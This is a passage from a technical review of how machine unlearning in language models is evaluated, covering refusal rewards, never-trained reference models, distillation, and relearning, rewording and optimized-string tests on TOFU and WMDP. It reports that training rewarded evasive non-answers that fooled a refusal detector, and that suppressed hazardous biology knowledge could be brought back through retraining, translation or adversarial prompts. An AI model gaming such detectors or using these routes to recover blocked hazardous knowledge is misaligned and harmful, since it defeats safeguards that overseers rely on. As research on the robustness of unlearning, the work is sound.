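One answer came from the 1.5B model, trained from a cold start on the word list with a refusal penalty. When asked how the Industrial Revolution influenced Karl Marx, it replied that its programming required it to follow laws and guidelines, including an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security", and that political subjects might be controversial. Most readers would call this a refusal, but the detector classified it as a non-refusal. In the median run with this reward, model size and starting point, the auditing model labelled every answer as refusal or avoidance, although the reward was meant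 to discourage refusals.

The reward formula may also be a cause, along with the detector's mistakes. Even an obvious refusal earns 0.4 if it contains no listed word, while an answer with a listed word earns 0. If the samples contain only refusals and leaking answers, the refusals score above the group average and GRPO reinforces them. The penalty can discourage refusals only if the model also produces some answers that neither refuse nor leak.

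The refusal reward led to the opposite mistake. When asked about Marlon Brando's acting technique and his most famous performances, a 7B model replied, "This method is transformative." The detector counted this as a refusal, although the model neither declined to answer nor said it didn't know.

GRPO can produce these shortcuts without any deliberate cheating by the model, because it needs only one sample that happens to score well and then makes similar answers more likely. A better detector would prevent these particular mistakes, but it would still measure only whether the model refuses.

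### Answers that the model never samples

A reward cannot reinforce an answer that the model never gives. If a successful answer has probability $p$, a group of $G$ samples contains at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, this is about 0.8% for a group of eight and only about 3% for a group of 32. Nearly every group therefore contains only failures, so its advantages are all zero.

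Balbastre and colleagues stopped a run if, on average, no more than 5% of the groups in the first pass through the data contained any difference in reward. With the rubric and a cold start, runs passed this check for five of the ten targets at 0.5B, two at 1.5B, one at 3B and none at 7B. After the warm-up, runs passed for all ten targets at every size. In trial runs with the word list on the 3B and 7B models, sampling 16 or 32 answers per question did not solve the problem of too few groups with differing rewards.

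RULE has the same limit. Zhang, Jin and colleagues note that models rarely refuse spontaneously, so nearly all the early rewards are low. Without the initial training on refusals, RULE's forget score was 71.4, not far below the original model's 76.9. When they replaced that training with an instruction during sampling to forget the target, the score was 44.2.

Graded rewards help in some cases. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) replaced PURGE's all-or-nothing score with two alternatives. One falls as the number of forbidden words rises, and the other gives more weight to the most important words. GRPO can then learn from a group in which every answer leaks, because some answers leak less than others. Training with the weighted reward took 500 steps to produce as much forgetting as the original reward did in 1,500. Both new rewards still count words, so a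 model that paraphrases the forbidden knowledge gets the same credit as one that has forgotten it.

Training can only reinforce successful answers that the model samples, which makes it harder to blame a bad result on the reward alone. The 1.5B and 7B models were both trained with the word list after warm-up, and the reward was the same. The 1.5B model then refused or avoided 99.2% of the new questions, while the 7B model did so for only 18.3%. The 7B model gave useful answers about the wider topic 95.8% of the time, but half its answers leaked. Before reinforcement learning, the warmed-up 1.5B model already refused or avoided 10% of the questions and the 7B model none, so the smaller model probably had more refusals to reinforce.

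The warm-up also favoured the rubric, because it trained the models on the kind of answer the rubric rewards and ended once more than 10% of sampled answers earned the full rubric score. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric's good results therefore don't show that it would be the best reward from a neutral starting point.

Because GRPO selects among answers the model can already give, it seems more likely to teach the model to avoid a topic than to remove what it knows. But training does change the weights, and the study didn't test whether the knowledge was still in them. It didn't compare the model with one that had never been trained on the material, or try to recover the knowledge through further training.

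The models were also small, and each combination of reward, starting point, model size and target had only one training run, so it's unclear how much the results would vary by chance. The leakage figures depend on another model's labels and cover only greedy decoding, so a model with no measured leakage might still reveal the facts when someone samples several answers to the same question.

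## Comparisons with models that never saw the data

On TOFU, a comparison with a model that never saw the target material takes fairly little compute. Researchers can fine-tune the same base model on the retain set alone and then ask it about the authors left out of that set.

### How a never-trained reference answers

In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked several versions of Llama-3.1-8B the 400 questions about 20 of TOFU's authors. GPT-4o judged each answer five times on whether it gave away specific information about the author, and the majority judgment was used. Kim and colleagues also asked indirect questions that leave out the author's name, such as one about the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books.

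| Model | Leakage on direct questions | Leakage on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Never-trained reference | 23.75% | 3.60% |
| GradDiff | 0.00% | 2.05% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 1.50% | 1.20% |
| NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% |
| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |

The reference model is counted as leaking on nearly a quarter of the direct questions, although it never saw the data being tested. Some of these answers are good guesses. When asked how Baku inspired an invented author named Elvin Mammadov, the model mentioned the city's rich history and diverse culture, which is close to the answer in the data set. Kim and colleagues attribute such matches to patterns the model learned from the other invented authors.

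GradDiff's score of zero therefore indicates something other than ignorance. RMU leaks far less than the reference when the question names the author, but when it doesn't, RMU leaks four times as much as the reference and almost as much as the original model. We would expect this if the name triggers the scrambling and the knowledge is mostly intact.

Kim and colleagues conclude that matching the never-trained reference is not enough, and aim for as little leakage as possible. Their system, CURE, does not change the original model's weights. It looks up the forbidden facts in a database, checks each draft answer against them and rewrites the answer if they overlap. CURE leaks on 2.25% of the direct questions, about a tenth of the reference's rate, although the model still holds all of the knowledge and the database holds a second copy.

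*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of guesses from models that never saw the data. One TOFU question is about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, who is a civil engineer. The most likely answers from one such reference model were that he is a professional videographer, a respected dermatologist in Taipei or a massage therapist. Two other reference models, trained with different random seeds, also assigned these answers fairly high probability.

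The unlearned models responded differently. The gradient-ascent model repeated the word "narratives", and the NPO model produced gibberish about hairdressers and electricians. The model trained to refuse replied that its understanding "doesn't cover that subject", but its other likely answers included "civil engineer".

On TOFU, the reference model, which never saw the data, gives fluent, specific guesses that are usually wrong. This is partly because it was fine-tuned on 3,600 questions about other authors, each with a definite answer, which didn't teach it to abstain. A reference model whose training included honest refusals might refuse more often.

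### A model trained without the biology

Because the facts in WMDP are real, a comparable reference model has to be trained from scratch on text without them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers extracted key terms from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. A weaker version kept flagged documents that a classifier judged harmless in the last stage of training. An unfiltered model with the same architecture and amount of training scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

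Chance level on these questions is nominally 25%, but a model can beat it without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gives 46%. They therefore built two stricter tests:

- For the first, they removed the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. This left 868 multiple-choice questions.
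- For the second, they hid the options. The software computes how likely the model finds each answer by itself, corrected for length, and picks the likeliest. This "cloze" test has 1,076 questions, because it can't include ones whose answer is, for instance, "all of the above".

The filtered models scored at chance on the cloze test. On the multiple-choice test they scored below the unfiltered model, but slightly above models that had read all the biology and then gone through Circuit Breaking. Circuit Breaking is a method similar to RMU that trains the activations on hazardous text to be at right angles to their original values. If a lower multiple-choice score meant more ignorance, the Circuit Breaking models would count as more ignorant than the filtered models, which never read the papers.

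The remaining points above chance probably come from test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on biology documents that another language model had rewritten to be false. This often raised the filtered models' scores, although false documents should not teach true facts. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit hints in the questions. A small rise in WMDP accuracy after further training is therefore weak evidence that old knowledge has come back.

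Two other comparisons separate the filtered models from the Circuit Breaking models more clearly. In one, an "open-book" test, the prompt contained a passage with the answer. The filtered models did well, as expected of models that lack a fact but can use it when it is supplied. The Circuit Breaking models had trouble even with the answer in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues count this as a useful extra defence, and for safety it is. But it suggests that Circuit Breaking makes the model worse at handling the topic, whether or not the model has lost the facts.

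They also fine-tuned the Circuit Breaking models and the filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous biology. The Circuit Breaking models quickly recovered their ability to answer the questions, but the filtered models did not. WikiText could hardly have supplied the answers, so most of the recovered knowledge must have already been in the weights. The filtered models even resisted 10,000 steps of training on the forget-set papers, about 305 million tokens.

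These models are imperfect references because keyword filters are imprecise. The filter may have left a few hazardous documents in the training data, and it certainly removed a good deal of harmless text that contained flagged keywords.

### Matching the reference's outputs almost perfectly

One could object that none of the unlearned models in these comparisons was trained toward the right target. Perhaps a model trained to behave exactly like one that never saw the data would lose the knowledge too.

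Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this directly, in a setting small enough to train everything from scratch:

1. They trained an original model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion tokens of Korean. Korean was the skill to forget.
2. They trained a never-trained reference with the same architecture on the English text alone.
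3. They trained the original model further, until its token probabilities on both English and Korean text matched those of the reference.
4. They trained a second network to match the reference in the same way, but started it from random weights.
5. They then trained both matched models and the reference on Korean for 500 steps, with several learning rates, and tracked how fast each one improved.

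The matching loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In one direction, with $p$ for the reference's distribution over the next token and $q$ for the matched model's, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. For both matched models it fell nearly to zero.

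In the last step, however, the matched model that had started as the original model relearned Korean much faster than the reference did, while the one that had started from random weights relearned it at about the reference's pace. This held at every learning rate.

An arithmetic version of the experiment had the same outcome. The models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The reference model was trained on extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

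The design rules out a poor choice of target as the explanation for the faster relearning. The target was the output of a model that had never learned Korean, which is the best possible target for an objective that targets outputs. The two matched models were trained with the same target and loss and ended up with almost the same outputs, but only one started from weights that contained any knowledge of Korean. Whatever made that model relearn faster must have survived in its weights while its outputs looked ignorant.

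Before the relearning step, all three models gave nearly the same token probabilities on text like the training text, so an ignorance test based on outputs could hardly have distinguished them. Even a test that compares the unlearned model with a never-trained reference, as TOFU's forget quality does, would have passed the model that still had the advantage.

The match was very close but not exact, and it covered only ordinary web text and arithmetic problems, so an unusual prompt might have exposed a difference. The original model had also been trained on twice as much text as the reference, and part of its advantage could come from learning new languages more easily in general. Training all three models on a language absent from their earlier training data would help check this. Korean and multiplication are also broad skills, whereas a single fact about one person might leave less behind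 in the weights or be easier to overwrite.

### Copying the outputs into a new network

Lee and colleagues then replaced the ideal target with ordinary unlearning. They applied GradDiff, maximum entropy and RMU to the original models and ran the same relearning test. All three methods suppressed the forbidden skill at first, but it came back quickly, even with RMU, whose loss acts on activations.

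Next they distilled each unlearned model by training a randomly initialized student to match its outputs. The students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the forbidden data.

A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it cannot acquire knowledge that the teacher retains but does not express in them.

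Distillation also copies whatever the teacher still shows. In the arithmetic setting, RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep. Maximum entropy left it with 1.3% and 80%. The student of the RMU model improved less than the others, and Lee and colleagues suggest this was because its teacher was poorer.

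Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried a partial version named UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights $\theta$ by shrinking them and adding random noise $N$,

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

and then repairs the damage by distilling from the undamaged copy. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from random weights. In between, relearning became slower as $\alpha$ increased. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped, while the arithmetic models needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining without the forbidden data, for 60 to 80% of the computing cost.

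Destroying more of the old weights took away more of the advantage in relearning speed, which is further evidence that those weights were its source.

The results on real hazardous knowledge are less impressive. On WMDP, with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B and $\alpha = 0.25$, UNDO made both maximum entropy and RMU more resistant to relearning. But it also lowered the MMLU score by nearly five points, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair phase, which used an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data.

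### Changing the order of the options

A simpler way to look for hidden knowledge is to ask the same question in a different form and compare the results with those of a reference model. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, did this with models that take images and text. They fine-tuned each original model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, including the 100 in the forget set, and each reference model on only the other 900. In the main experiments, they used six methods and three learning rates to produce 234 unlearned models.

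The reference models never trained on the forget-set questions but still answered 77 to 85% of them correctly, because general knowledge and the pictures were often enough. The original models scored 95 to 100%. Successful unlearning should therefore lower accuracy by only about 20 points. A model that drops to 30% has lost, or is suppressing, much more than it learned from the forget set.

At first, Khan and colleagues found no sign of hidden knowledge when they rotated or reversed the answer options. The unlearned models corrected their wrong answers about as often as the reference models did. But there may have been little knowledge to find, because reordering the options removed most of the original models' lead over the reference models. The original models had probably memorized which letter went with each question.

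The researchers then retrained one of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on four rotations of every question, so that it had to learn the content of the answer. They held out the reversed order as a new test. On the ScienceQA benchmark, when the unlearned models got a question wrong in the original order, they now answered it correctly in every other order 25% of the time, compared with 6% for the reference. On a second benchmark, MMBench, the figures were close, at 9% and 7%.

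The ScienceQA result is consistent with suppression, but the comparison is fragile. The reference model answered 82 of the 100 forget-set questions correctly, which left only 18 to recover, so its 6% recovery rate represents a single question. If its true recovery rate were 25%, it would still recover one or none about 4% of the time. The experiment also used only one random seed.

A second problem is that the two percentages are based on different questions. The reference model's 18 mistakes are presumably on hard questions. Unlearning often pushed accuracy below the reference model's level, so an unlearned model also misses easy questions that it could answer from general knowledge. It can get these right in a new order without remembering the forget set.

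A fairer comparison would count only questions that the reference fails. The 25% still shows that the format caused many of the wrong answers in the original order, so a test in that order alone would overstate the forgetting.

### Comparing the insides of the models

Researchers can also compare an unlearned model's internal activations with those of its reference. Khan and colleagues did this for the 170 of their 234 models that still scored at least 70% on the retain set. In accuracy on the forget and retain sets, 132 of the 170 were closer to the reference than the original model was. In average activations near the last layer, only 11 were closer, and none by more than 2.2%.

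This is weaker evidence against unlearning than it looks, because a step in almost any direction would have the same effect. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a random step is nearly at right angles to the line that leads to the reference, and it increases the distance. The result shows that unlearning did not move the activations towards the reference, but it does not show that the knowledge is still there. We also don't know how far apart two equally valid references would be, since each setting had only one.

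In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) measured that variation by training ten reference models with different random seeds. They studied image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-Tiny), not language models, and the task was to forget a whole class of images.

They also prove that a model can match a reference's outputs perfectly and still have different representations. For example, doubling the values produced by a network's last hidden layer and halving the output layer's weights leaves the outputs unchanged. The modified network contains no extra knowledge, so the theorem alone doesn't establish whether a model has leftover knowledge.

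To get around such trivial differences, Yong and colleagues used a similarity score named CKA, which ignores rotation and overall scale and compares how two networks arrange the same images relative to each other. A score of 1 means the same arrangement. They also retrained some models on five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes through those images (epochs) before accuracy on the class reached 90%. The methods in this table had all brought that accuracy down to almost zero:

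| Model | CKA with the references, forgotten class | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained reference | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | None of 3 | – | – |

The similarity scores are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Pairs of references scored between about 0.78 and 0.84, and all four unlearned models fall well outside that range. SSD and POUR-D also relearned the class sooner than the references while keeping more of their other abilities, which is good evidence of leftover knowledge. SCRUB's fast recovery is weaker evidence because its accuracy on everything else was 0%, so it may have labelled nearly every picture with the forgotten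 class.

However, lower similarity to the references did not mean faster recovery. Amnesiac was by far the least similar and never recovered. POUR-D, which is designed to act on representations, was the most similar and still recovered faster than SSD. An unusual representation is therefore a sign that someone has altered the model, but finding out whether the model has kept the knowledge requires a further test.

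### FADE, and what a perfect score would mean

The most complete comparison of outputs so far is FADE (functional alignment for distributional equivalence), the metric that Cho and colleagues propose. They introduced it because TOFU's forget quality depends on which wording of an answer one checks. After gradient ascent on the smallest forget set, the base-10 logarithm of forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model still gave some of the original answers word for word. When they scored the original wording in place of the rewording, the figure was −31.05. (Even −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, so the model would still have failed the test. The mistake would be to read the rise as progress.)

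FADE does without fixed answers. For each question $x$, the researchers sample 100 answers from the never-trained reference and 100 from the unlearned model, and compute how likely each model finds the other's answers. With $p_r$ for the reference's probabilities and $p_u$ for those of the unlearned model,

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(y \mid x)}{p_u(y \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right]$$

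FADE is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the two models' distributions over whole answers. Suppose the reference model gives the answer "photographer" with probability 0.50, "dermatologist" with 0.45 and "I don't know" with 0.05. A model that gives these answers with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 has a FADE of about 4.4. A model that swaps the reference's first two probabilities has a FADE of about 0.01, because it gives each answer about as often as the reference does. FADE penalizes a model for refusing more often than the reference, whereas scoring by refusal rate rewards it.

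Two reference models with different random seeds don't score exactly zero against each other either, so Cho and colleagues used that score as a baseline. None of the five methods they tried on TOFU came near it. NPO and refusal training levelled off far above it, and gradient ascent and GradDiff got worse the longer they ran.

Among models that fail the comparison, FADE mostly measures how strangely they behave, not how much knowledge they kept. The score has no upper limit, and gibberish raises it enormously because the reference model gives gibberish a very low probability. Some unlearned models ended up further from the reference than the original model, even though the original had all the knowledge.

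A perfect FADE score would not prove removal either. Lee and colleagues trained the original model to imitate a reference model that had never seen the data. The two models had nearly the same token probabilities, so the imitator's FADE on similar text should be close to the baseline, yet it relearned Korean much faster than the reference did. Training a model with FADE as the loss would in effect repeat that experiment.

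Conversely, a student distilled from a maximum-entropy model would probably score badly on FADE, because it copies that model's nearly uniform probabilities, which a never-trained reference would be unlikely to produce. But in the relearning tests, such students regained the forbidden skill much more slowly than the models they had copied.

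## Relearning, rephrasing and trace-detection tests

For most of the knowledge that people want to unlearn, there is no reference model that was never trained on it. But researchers can still learn something from a single unlearned model by giving it a test that its training didn't target. A model that has lost a fact should fail every question that depends on it, while one that only blocks the fact should fail the kinds of question its training covered but may still answer others.

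If an untargeted test brings out the fact, and the test didn't supply it, the model still had it. A test that brings out nothing doesn't show that the fact is gone, because the block may just be broader than the test.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after the original training and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is that the mutual information between the two is zero:

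$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so researchers estimate it. They split the forgotten facts into two groups, retrain the unlearned model on one group and test it on the other. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help with the rest. For example, the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain gives no hint about when *Pac-Man* came out. If retraining the model on the first date lets it give the second, the model must already have known the second date.

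They applied GradDiff, RMU and training on false answers to Llama-3-8B. Three of their data sets cover facts from the original training: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from separate subject areas, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, then retrained on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested on another 157. Their measure is

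$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning had lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. This somewhat overstates the share of knowledge recovered, because both accuracies include correct guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a model that guessed every answer would have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, and the margin above chance would be 81% of the original's.

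Stronger unlearning did not help much. Accuracy on the forgotten years remained high after retraining, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce retain-set accuracy to 25%.

The result was different for the fourth data set, random birth years for invented people, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but GradDiff and training on false answers had rates below 35%. A model that had never been trained on the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, models unlearned with the two output-targeting methods did little better than that. These methods may therefore have removed most of the birth years, while RMU, whose loss acts on activations, only hid them.

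Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to erase. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach invented facts by fine-tuning, overstate how well unlearning removes facts learned in the original training. But they tried only one such data set, and the result was sensitive to its details. Retraining did recover the information with an earlier version that accidentally contained some names twice with different birthdays.

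Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can find knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran GradDiff on only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and stayed at 82% on other people's birthdays. GradDiff had left the layers trained on the birthdays unchanged, and retraining brought accuracy back to 83%. They caution that the test could still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network, because uncovering some facts would then not uncover the others.

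### Rewording and training on unrelated text

Doshi and Stickland left the weights alone at first and changed only the questions. They rewrote them as poems, replaced technical terms with everyday words, translated them into other languages, or put five solved questions from another subject in front. They tested RMU and LLMU. The third column of numbers gives the best accuracy that any of these changes produced on WMDP's biology questions, and the last gives the accuracy after further training on ordinary web pages:

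| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | Best reworded version | After training on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 72.0% |

Doshi and Stickland emphasize that rewording can raise accuracy more than tenfold. But the largest relative increase, for Llama with LLMU on the cybersecurity questions, was from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the 25% expected by chance. The unlearned models often give no answer, so a rise towards 25% may only mean they have started guessing.

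The clearest case is Llama with LLMU on the biology questions. Its accuracies over all questions and over answered questions imply that it answered about 5% of the questions in English and 77% in Hindi. It got 48.6% of the answered Hindi questions right, far more than guessing would give. For the other three models in the table, the best reworded score is close to chance or below it, and is slightly inflated because it was picked from many versions. Rewording alone therefore shows leftover knowledge in some of these models but gives little evidence about whether the others kept any.

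Training on random web pages gives much stronger evidence that the models had kept the knowledge. All four returned to within two points of their original accuracy. They could hardly have learned the answers to specialized biology questions from those pages, and it would be a strange coincidence if each model had learned about as much as it had lost.

Even a badly damaged model may keep its knowledge. In a separate experiment, Doshi and Stickland used LLMU to make Zephyr forget biology in general. Its perplexity on web text rose from 7.9 to about two billion, so it could no longer predict ordinary English, and its accuracy on biology exam questions fell from 64.6% to 7.4%. After training on web pages, it scored 64.7%. It may have recovered partly because they applied LLMU with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction on top of them. A method that changed all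 the weights might do more lasting damage.

### Related text and multi-hop questions

Someone who asks a company to unlearn a novel probably wants more than the exact sentences removed. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether common measures of unlearning give the same result on text related to the forget set as on the forget set itself.

They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction about them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel. They scored the fan fiction with a measure that uses a sentence's least likely tokens to estimate whether the model has trained on it. The more a sentence differed from the novel in the model's internal activations, the less unlearned it looked. However, the model had also trained on the fan fiction, which was not in the forget set, so the measure may simply have detected that training correctly.

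Their main experiment avoided this problem by generating new sentences. A sentence qualified if training on the forget set made it more likely, if it was fluent, and if its activations were far from those of the forget set. They compared 100 such sentences with the forget set in 18 unlearned models, one for each combination of three original models, three forget sets and two methods (NPO and RMU). They used seven measures for each model, for a total of 126 comparisons.

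In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the two averages differed by more than half a standard deviation. The related sentences looked less unlearned in 68 of these cases and more unlearned in the other nine. Gaps this large were most common for the novel (38 of 42 comparisons), followed by WMDP's biology texts (22 of 42) and a set of toxic comments (17 of 42). None of the seven measures was consistent throughout.

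The result shows that a good score on the forget set doesn't carry over to related text. It is weaker evidence that the unlearned models kept the knowledge, because the new sentences may be easier for any model to predict. Jia and colleagues chose them partly because the original model gave them high probability, and a model never trained on the novel might do the same. A fairer measure of retained knowledge would compare the gap with the same gap in such a model.

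Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, look for the facts themselves, using questions that take more than one step. A direct question is "Who wrote *The Shining*?" A multi-hop version asks who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance, so the model has to work out the book before it can name Stephen King. They build the questions as follows:

1. Ask the original model about a person, and turn its replies into simple facts of the form "*The Shining*, written by, Stephen King".
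2. Ask about the new names in those facts, and repeat, with fewer new names at each stage.
3. Link the facts into chains of up to three steps and turn each chain into a question.
4. Keep only the questions that the original model answers correctly.

The researchers tested gradient ascent, NPO and several other methods, but not RMU. They report that multi-hop questions and alternative names, such as "Stephen Edwin King", brought out facts that simpler benchmarks had counted as forgotten. They also traced activations and found that direct questions usually follow a dominant route through the network, which unlearning disrupts, while multi-hop questions often take other routes that stay intact. This would explain how a loss computed on direct answers can be low while the fact can still be retrieved.

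The multi-hop question doesn't contain the answer, so the test doesn't teach it to the model. The model might still guess correctly, since Stephen King is a natural answer to any question about a horror novel. Shah and colleagues score removal by average accuracy, so correct guesses count as leftover knowledge.

### Tests that may teach the answers

Feng and colleagues object that a recovery test may teach the model the knowledge it is meant to detect. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions, which concern other authors, rose significantly. The model can't have known anything about these people, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions were written. If an unlearned model improved in the same way, a tester might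 wrongly conclude that it had recovered the knowledge.

Their second example is an attack that places an optimized string of 100 tokens before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that the right answers behind a 55% score on WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions take up about 1,430 bits, so the string could encode them. To see whether this could matter in practice, they overtrained a small Llama model on the WMDP questions and used seven of those questions to optimize a string on it. The string raised the accuracy of the Llama model without this training from 39.9% to 53.8%.

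That is a good reason to distrust such attacks, but it does not show that the string contained the answers. The string might instead have helped the model use knowledge it already had, or led it to use a test-taking trick, such as picking the longest option.

Several recovery tests largely avoid the objection that the test itself teaches the model the answers. Doshi and Stickland retrained on unrelated text, which supplies almost none of the answers. Rewording the questions adds nothing to the weights, though solved examples in the prompt might teach the model a little about the format. In their experiments on Korean, Lee and colleagues gave the same retraining to a reference model never trained on the material, which directly measures how much the retraining teaches. Retraining on the tested facts is open to the objection unless there is such a reference model.

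Deeb and Roger's design partly avoids this problem. They chose independent facts for this reason, and their birthday control showed that retraining taught an ignorant model very little. But they ran no such control for the other three data sets. Dividing by the original model's accuracy doesn't make up for the missing control, because a trick learned in retraining would raise both models' scores.

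The dates of historical events are probably the safest of the three, because the wording of the options gives few clues. The options for Juan Carlos, for example, are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. On WMDP, removing near-duplicates keeps one question from giving away another, but 628 practice questions could still teach a model to pick the longest option. Recovering the dates is therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge than recovering WMDP answers.

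Feng and colleagues also show that results depend on the scoring method. After retraining, unlearned models recovered most of their WMDP accuracy when they were scored on the probabilities of the letters A to D, but much less when they were scored on the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially after NPO. With the optimized string, the score was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

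They conclude that such tests are inconclusive, but the poor text score doesn't cancel out the correct letter choices. A model can't consistently choose the right letter without some information about the answer. If the test didn't supply that information, the model must have it, and the poor text score shows only that some ways of eliciting it are still blocked.

### JensUn

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the view that output losses only suppress knowledge. Its method, JensUn, trains the model to answer every forget-set question with "No idea". A retain loss keeps the model's probabilities on other questions close to the original model's.

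It differs from ordinary "I don't know" training in how it measures the distance from the target. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average. When the target is a single token, to which the model gives probability $q$, the formula simplifies to

$$L(q) = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[q \log q - (1+q)\log(1+q)\right]$$

This falls from $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ at $q = 0$ to zero at $q = 1$. The ordinary loss, $-\log q$, has the same minimum but no upper limit. Suppressing the knowledge would be enough to minimize either loss.

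However, the training is gentler. At $q = 0.001$, the pull on the target token's logit is about 290 times weaker than with the ordinary loss. Singh and colleagues argue that this lets them train much longer without ruining the model.

They tested JensUn on 100 questions about little-known historical facts, such as details of the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They asked each question in 15 wordings, with and without three solved questions before it. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed every version. By this worst-case measure, JensUn lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 76% to 0%, while RMU lowered it to 19% and NPO to 6%. For Phi-3-Mini, the score fell from 82% to 3%, slightly worse than NPO's 1%. On RWKU, which covers famous people, it fell from 91.0% to 16.3% on fill-in-the-blank items and from 78.6% to 6.1% on questions.

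These scores alone say little about removal, because a model that replies "No idea" to every version gets 0%. The relearning results matter more. Singh and colleagues retrained the Llama models for 600 steps on 200 general-knowledge questions that had nothing to do with the forgotten facts:

| Method | Unlearning steps | Worst-case accuracy before retraining | After retraining | Answer quality before retraining |
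|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 200 | 2% | 51% | 0.18 |
| GradDiff | 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.03 |
| NPO | 200 | 6% | 8% | 0.20 |
| NPO | 2,000 | 10% | 26% | 0.15 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 27% | 0.44 |
| JensUn | 2,000 | 1% | 8% | 0.39 |

Answer quality is how often a judge model prefers the unlearned model's replies to the original model's on general requests. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means the two are equally good. After 2,000 steps, GradDiff resists retraining completely, but the model is nearly useless. JensUn is the only method in the table that combines a low score after retraining with reasonably good answers.

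The resistance to relearning depends more on the length of the unlearning training than on the loss. After 200 steps of unlearning, the model scored 0%, but retraining it on general-knowledge questions raised its score to 27%, more than a third of what the original model could answer. Those questions can't have taught it these facts, so the unlearning had only suppressed them. After 2,000 steps, the same retraining brought the score to 8%, and retraining on the retain set, which covers related historical topics, brought it to 18%.

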